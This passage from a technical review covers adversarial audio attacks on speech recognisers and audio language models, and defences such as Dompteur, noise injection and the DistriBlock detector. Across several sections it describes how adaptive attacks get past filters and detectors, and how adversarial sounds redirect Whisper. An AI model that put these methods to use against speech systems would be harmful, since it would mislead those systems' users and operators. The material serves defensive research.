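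The diffusion model was the hardest to control. With no limit on masking or energy, the attack reached a WER of 2% on the direct model but only 47% on the diffusion model, even with a perturbation 8 dB stronger. Much of the diffusion model's resistance comes from randomness, since its WER fell to 27% when the researchers fixed the random noise in advance so that the attacker could plan for it.

Masking also makes attacks on recognisers less successful. *Dompteur* reports attacks on an unprotected version of Kaldi, using 50 recordings each of speech, birdsong and music. Adding the masking constraint reduced the number of successful attacks from 50 to 37 for speech, from 50 to 5 for birdsong and from 45 to 3 for music. These figures depend on the target text and the length of the search. Schönherr and colleagues, who allowed up to 5,000 steps instead of 2,000, had far more success with music.

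### Playing the sound in a room

An attacker who plays the sound through a loudspeaker has to hide the perturbation at the listener's ear and make it work at the microphone, and the loudspeaker and room alter the sound differently on its way to each. Suppose a perturbation is 5 dB below a threshold set by a lower-frequency masker. If a small loudspeaker weakens the masker by 12 dB but the perturbation by only 2 dB, the threshold falls by at least 12 dB and the perturbation ends up at least 5 dB above it. Rooms also absorb some frequencies faster than others, so the masker's echo can die away before the perturbation's.

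A perturbation also needs more energy to survive playback. In a file, it can rely on fine details of the waveform, but during playback echoes blur those details and background noise can drown out the faintest parts.

*An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* measures both effects. To prepare an attack for playback, the algorithm tests eight copies of the recording at every step, each with different simulated echoes. The results below are averages over four target phrases.

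| Attack | Examples found | SNR | WER in simulated rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy penalty | 94.5% | 22.7 dB | 100% |
| Masking penalty | 95.5% | 7.1 dB | 100% |
| Energy penalty, trained with echoes | 71.5% | 15.6 dB | 37% |
| Masking penalty, trained with echoes | 76.5% | 3.6 dB | 26% |

At an SNR of 3.6 dB, the perturbation has about two-thirds of the recording's average amplitude, and listeners called few of these clips clean. The masked attack succeeded more often, perhaps simply because its perturbation had 12 dB more energy relative to the recording.

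Success in simulated rooms hardly carried over to a real one. The researchers played each file ten times in a small office, with the loudspeaker 50 cm from the microphone. The attacks trained with echoes had a WER of 94.8% without masking and 97.4% with it, and no playback produced the exact target. (One table appears to swap two labels, but the text and the other tables support these figures.) At 3 metres, the unmasked attack had a WER of 99%.

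The researchers then trained the unmasked attack on echoes closer to those of the office, using one target phrase. The WER fell to 75%, and 8.4% of playbacks produced the exact target. If they played all 50 files ten times, 42 of the 500 playbacks succeeded, and 20 of those came from two files that worked every time. The paper reports no such test for the masked attack. It also cites an earlier attack on Kaldi that had a WER of 74% in another office but did worse when its training matched the room more closely, so it isn't clear that matching generally helps.

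These results give little support to the idea that one recording can be both well masked and reliable in an ordinary room. They don't rule out attacks through the air, though. The same paper mentions an earlier attack that worked at up to 6 metres, with noise shaped to resemble background sounds such as birdsong.

### Removing what people cannot hear

Dompteur, named after the French word for a tamer, is a modified version of Kaldi that removes inaudible sound before recognition. It calculates the MPEG-1 masking threshold for the incoming audio and compares each frequency component with it. If S(n,k) is the level of frequency bin k in frame n, H(n,k) is the threshold and Φ is a margin in decibels, the filter multiplies each component by:

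$$M(n,k) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } S(n,k) \le H(n,k) + \Phi \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With Φ at 0 dB, the filter removes only components below the model's threshold of audibility. Raising Φ to 12 dB also removes components up to 12 dB above that threshold, which people may well hear. A second filter removes everything below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz, where there is little speech.

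*Dompteur* retrains the recogniser on filtered speech because filtering alone causes more errors. The filter raised the WER of ordinary Kaldi on normal speech from 5.90% to 8.74%, so Kaldi had been using sounds that the hearing model classes as inaudible. After retraining, the WER was 6.10% on filtered speech and 6.33% on unfiltered speech, which suggests that the system had learned to recognise speech without most of those sounds.

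An attack that keeps its perturbation under the masking threshold should fail against this system, and the original masked attack on Kaldi never succeeded against it. An attacker who knows about the defence can include both filters in the gradient calculation and drop the masking constraint. The developers tested this adaptive attack on 50 speech recordings with the target "send secret financial report". They tried four step sizes and kept the successful example with the least noise for each recording. A negative segmental SNR means that the perturbation is typically stronger than the speech.

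| System and attack | WER on normal speech | Successful attacks | Segmental SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, no masking | 5.90% | 50 of 50 | 5.8 dB |
| Kaldi, masking | 5.90% | 37 of 50 | 8.7 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 0 dB | 6.10% | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 3 dB | 6.13% | 50 of 50 | 0.9 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 6 dB | 6.45% | 46 of 50 | −4.7 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 9 dB | 6.68% | 27 of 50 | −7.1 dB |
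| Dompteur, Φ = 12 dB | 7.37% | 2 of 50 | −15.6 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 14 dB | 7.83% | 0 of 50 | – |

The paper's main result is that the defence forces attackers to add an average of 24.33 dB of noise. This figure is the difference in noise level between the masked attack on Kaldi and the attack on Dompteur at Φ = 12 dB, where only two attempts succeeded. At Φ = 0 dB, where the filter removes only inaudible sound, every attack succeeded and the perturbation was about 5 dB stronger than in the masked attack on Kaldi.

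That increase is probably modest partly because the filter removes inaudible components but not inaudible changes to audible ones. It compares the threshold with the level of the whole component, which combines speech and perturbation. If a component of speech is at 60 dB and the threshold there is 50 dB, the component passes through along with any perturbation in the same bin. A perturbation at 35 dB would be 15 dB below the threshold and would change the component's level by about half a decibel at most, but it would still reach the recogniser. A larger Φ leaves fewer components for an attacker to alter, but it also removes speech that the system could have used. At Φ = 12 dB, the system makes about 25% more errors on normal speech than unmodified Kaldi.

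Results for other sounds were similar at strict settings. At Φ = 12 dB, the adaptive attack succeeded on 5 of 50 birdsong recordings and 3 of 50 music recordings. At Φ = 0 dB, it succeeded on all 100 recordings. The perturbations in music were then 3 dB quieter by segmental SNR than those of the unmasked attack on Kaldi. Without the masking filter, cutting off more low and high frequencies hardly changed the noise level because the attacker moved the perturbation into the remaining band.

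The developers also asked 355 people on Mechanical Turk to rate the sound quality of the examples. The version people heard accounted for 82% of the variation in ratings of speech, and the developers conclude that the defence pushes attacks into the audible range. Their main statistical test compares all the versions together, including the clean original and a deliberately noisy one. Those two alone could make the result significant, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the defence. Only two speech attacks had succeeded at Φ = 12 dB, so the study's two sets of speech clips can represent that setting only narrowly.

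### Adding noise under the threshold

A defender can also cover inaudible sound with noise instead of removing it. *Defending Against Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples Using Proportional Additive Gaussian Noise* (Mendes and Hogan, 2020) adds random noise to each frequency component, with more where the masking threshold is higher. For a component with threshold θ, the noise has a mean of 3kθ and a standard deviation of kθ, where k sets its strength. At k = 1/6, the mean is half the threshold, and a value three standard deviations above the mean equals the threshold. An attacker who keeps a perturbation below the masking threshold also puts the most energy where the threshold is highest, so the noise is strongest where the perturbation is likely to be strongest.

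In a student research project, Mendes and Hogan tested a defence on Lingvo against Qin and colleagues' masked attack, and compared it with two simpler defences. One of these, quantisation, rounds each sample to the nearest multiple of 256.

| Defence | WER against the attacker's text | WER on clean speech | WER of altered speech against the original words |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 compression | 132% | 6.4% | 14.6% |
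| Quantisation | 135% | 4.9% | 10.0% |
| Proportional noise | 135% | 3.1% | 19.4% |

All three defences kept Lingvo from returning the attacker's text. The noise did the least harm to clean speech but was the worst at recovering the original words from altered speech. The noise is therefore a reasonable defence against an attacker who doesn't know about it, but the comparison gives little evidence that following the masking threshold blocks attacks better than plain rounding.

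Mendes and Hogan expect the randomness to make adaptive attacks harder but didn't test any, whereas Dompteur was tested against them. An attacker could average the loss over many random samples of the noise, much as attackers average over simulated rooms. The noise requires no retraining, so it is easier to add to an existing recogniser than Dompteur's filter.

### Defences that do not use masking

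Any defence that adds another condition for attackers to satisfy may force them to use louder perturbations. DistriBlock, a detector by Pizarro and colleagues, examines how a recogniser distributes probability among possible characters or word pieces at each step, because an altered recording often makes the recogniser's output less certain. It contains no model of hearing. Given one clean and one altered recording, its simplest version ranked the altered one as more suspicious about 99% of the time on average, whether or not the attack used masking, so masking did not help attackers evade it.

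Pizarro and colleagues' adaptive attack adjusts an existing adversarial example until the probabilities look normal. The table gives the average dB_x, with the minus sign that they leave out.

| Recogniser | Ordinary attack | Masked attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, Italian | −44.5 dB | −38.5 dB | −18.4 dB |
| LSTM, English | −33.3 dB | −31.9 dB | −14.0 dB |
| LSTM, English, with language model | −36.5 dB | −33.9 dB | −17.5 dB |
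| wav2vec, Mandarin | −31.4 dB | −30.7 dB | −4.6 dB |
| wav2vec, German | −50.9 dB | −41.5 dB | −11.2 dB |
| Transformer, Mandarin | −49.4 dB | −32.7 dB | −9.5 dB |
| Transformer, English | −53.5 dB | −37.7 dB | −15.5 dB |

Evading the detector raised the perturbation's peak by between 19 and 40 dB. The quietest average for adaptive examples was −18.4 dB, while every average for ordinary examples was below −31 dB. The adaptive examples still produced the target text almost every time, and the detector's average accuracy fell to between 45% and 61%, depending on the version. Most quieter adaptive examples failed to fool the detector. Part of the increase came from how the attackers searched, so a better search might evade the detector with less noise.

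*WaveGuard* gives a similar result for another kind of detector, which alters the incoming audio and raises an alarm if the transcript changes. An adaptive attack on DeepSpeech needed an average dB_x of −45.3 dB with no defence and −44.1 dB against simple filtering. It needed −15.1 dB when the defence rebuilt the audio from a mel spectrogram, which records energy in bands spaced roughly like those of human hearing. This supports the use of hearing-based representations, though a mel spectrogram discards fine detail throughout the recording and doesn't calculate what one sound masks.

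### Stopping attacks or making them audible

The evidence that Dompteur makes successful attacks noisier is much stronger than the evidence that it stops them. Attacks became rare only at settings that also discard audible speech. Even at Φ = 14 dB, the result of no successes in 50 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of almost 6%. *Dompteur* acknowledges that attacks might still work with other recordings, texts or strategies, and its stated aim was to make attacks easy to hear while accepting that some will succeed.

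Listeners could already hear many of the masked perturbations made for undefended recognisers, so the defence often makes a noticeable noise obvious. This could matter in a meeting or a living room, where the worse sound might lead someone to question the recording.

The tests of Dompteur used Kaldi, trained on about 81 hours of newspaper readings. No test of it on Whisper appears to have been published. Whisper still needs a defence, since *Controlling Whisper* (2024) shows that one short adversarial sound can make it translate speech when its user has asked for a transcript. Applying Dompteur's method in full would mean retraining Whisper on filtered speech, a much larger job than retraining Kaldi. Filtering the input without retraining could make Whisper less accurate, as it did with Kaldi.

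Researchers have tried simpler defences on newer systems. Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, suggests a low-pass filter against attacks that suppress Whisper's output. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) tests attacks on a language model that accepts audio. Full-strength noise reduction stopped every attack re-recorded on an iPhone, but 70% of the attacks still worked when the researchers supplied the original file. EnCodec, a neural audio compressor, stopped nearly all of them. The researchers expect attackers who know about these defences to get around them. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) also lists defences that clean the audio with diffusion models or compare the transcript of a segment with that of the whole recording.

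### When nobody is listening

Making an attack audible protects a system only if someone hears it, recognises that something is wrong and can act in time. An attacker has no need to hide the distortion when software transcribes uploaded videos or recorded calls that nobody plays, or when a voice assistant responds in an empty room.

Software could try to detect the noise instead, but ordinary recordings are noisy too. When Pizarro and colleagues added everyday background sounds to speech, the noise peaked on average at between −4.5 and −7.9 dB relative to the speech. By this measure, the everyday noise was louder than the adaptive perturbations for all seven recognisers, although by segmental SNR the perturbations were stronger for five of them. Rejecting every recording with this much noise would shut out many genuine users.

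Comparing transcripts before and after noise removal worked better, separating the adaptive examples from clean speech with an average accuracy of 88% to 97% and from noisy speech with 86% to 95%. But Pizarro and colleagues had designed those examples to evade only the first detector. An attacker who prepared for a similar filtering check in *WaveGuard* needed only about 1 dB more distortion than with no defence. Evading both of Pizarro and colleagues' checks at once might take much more noise, but they didn't test such an attack.
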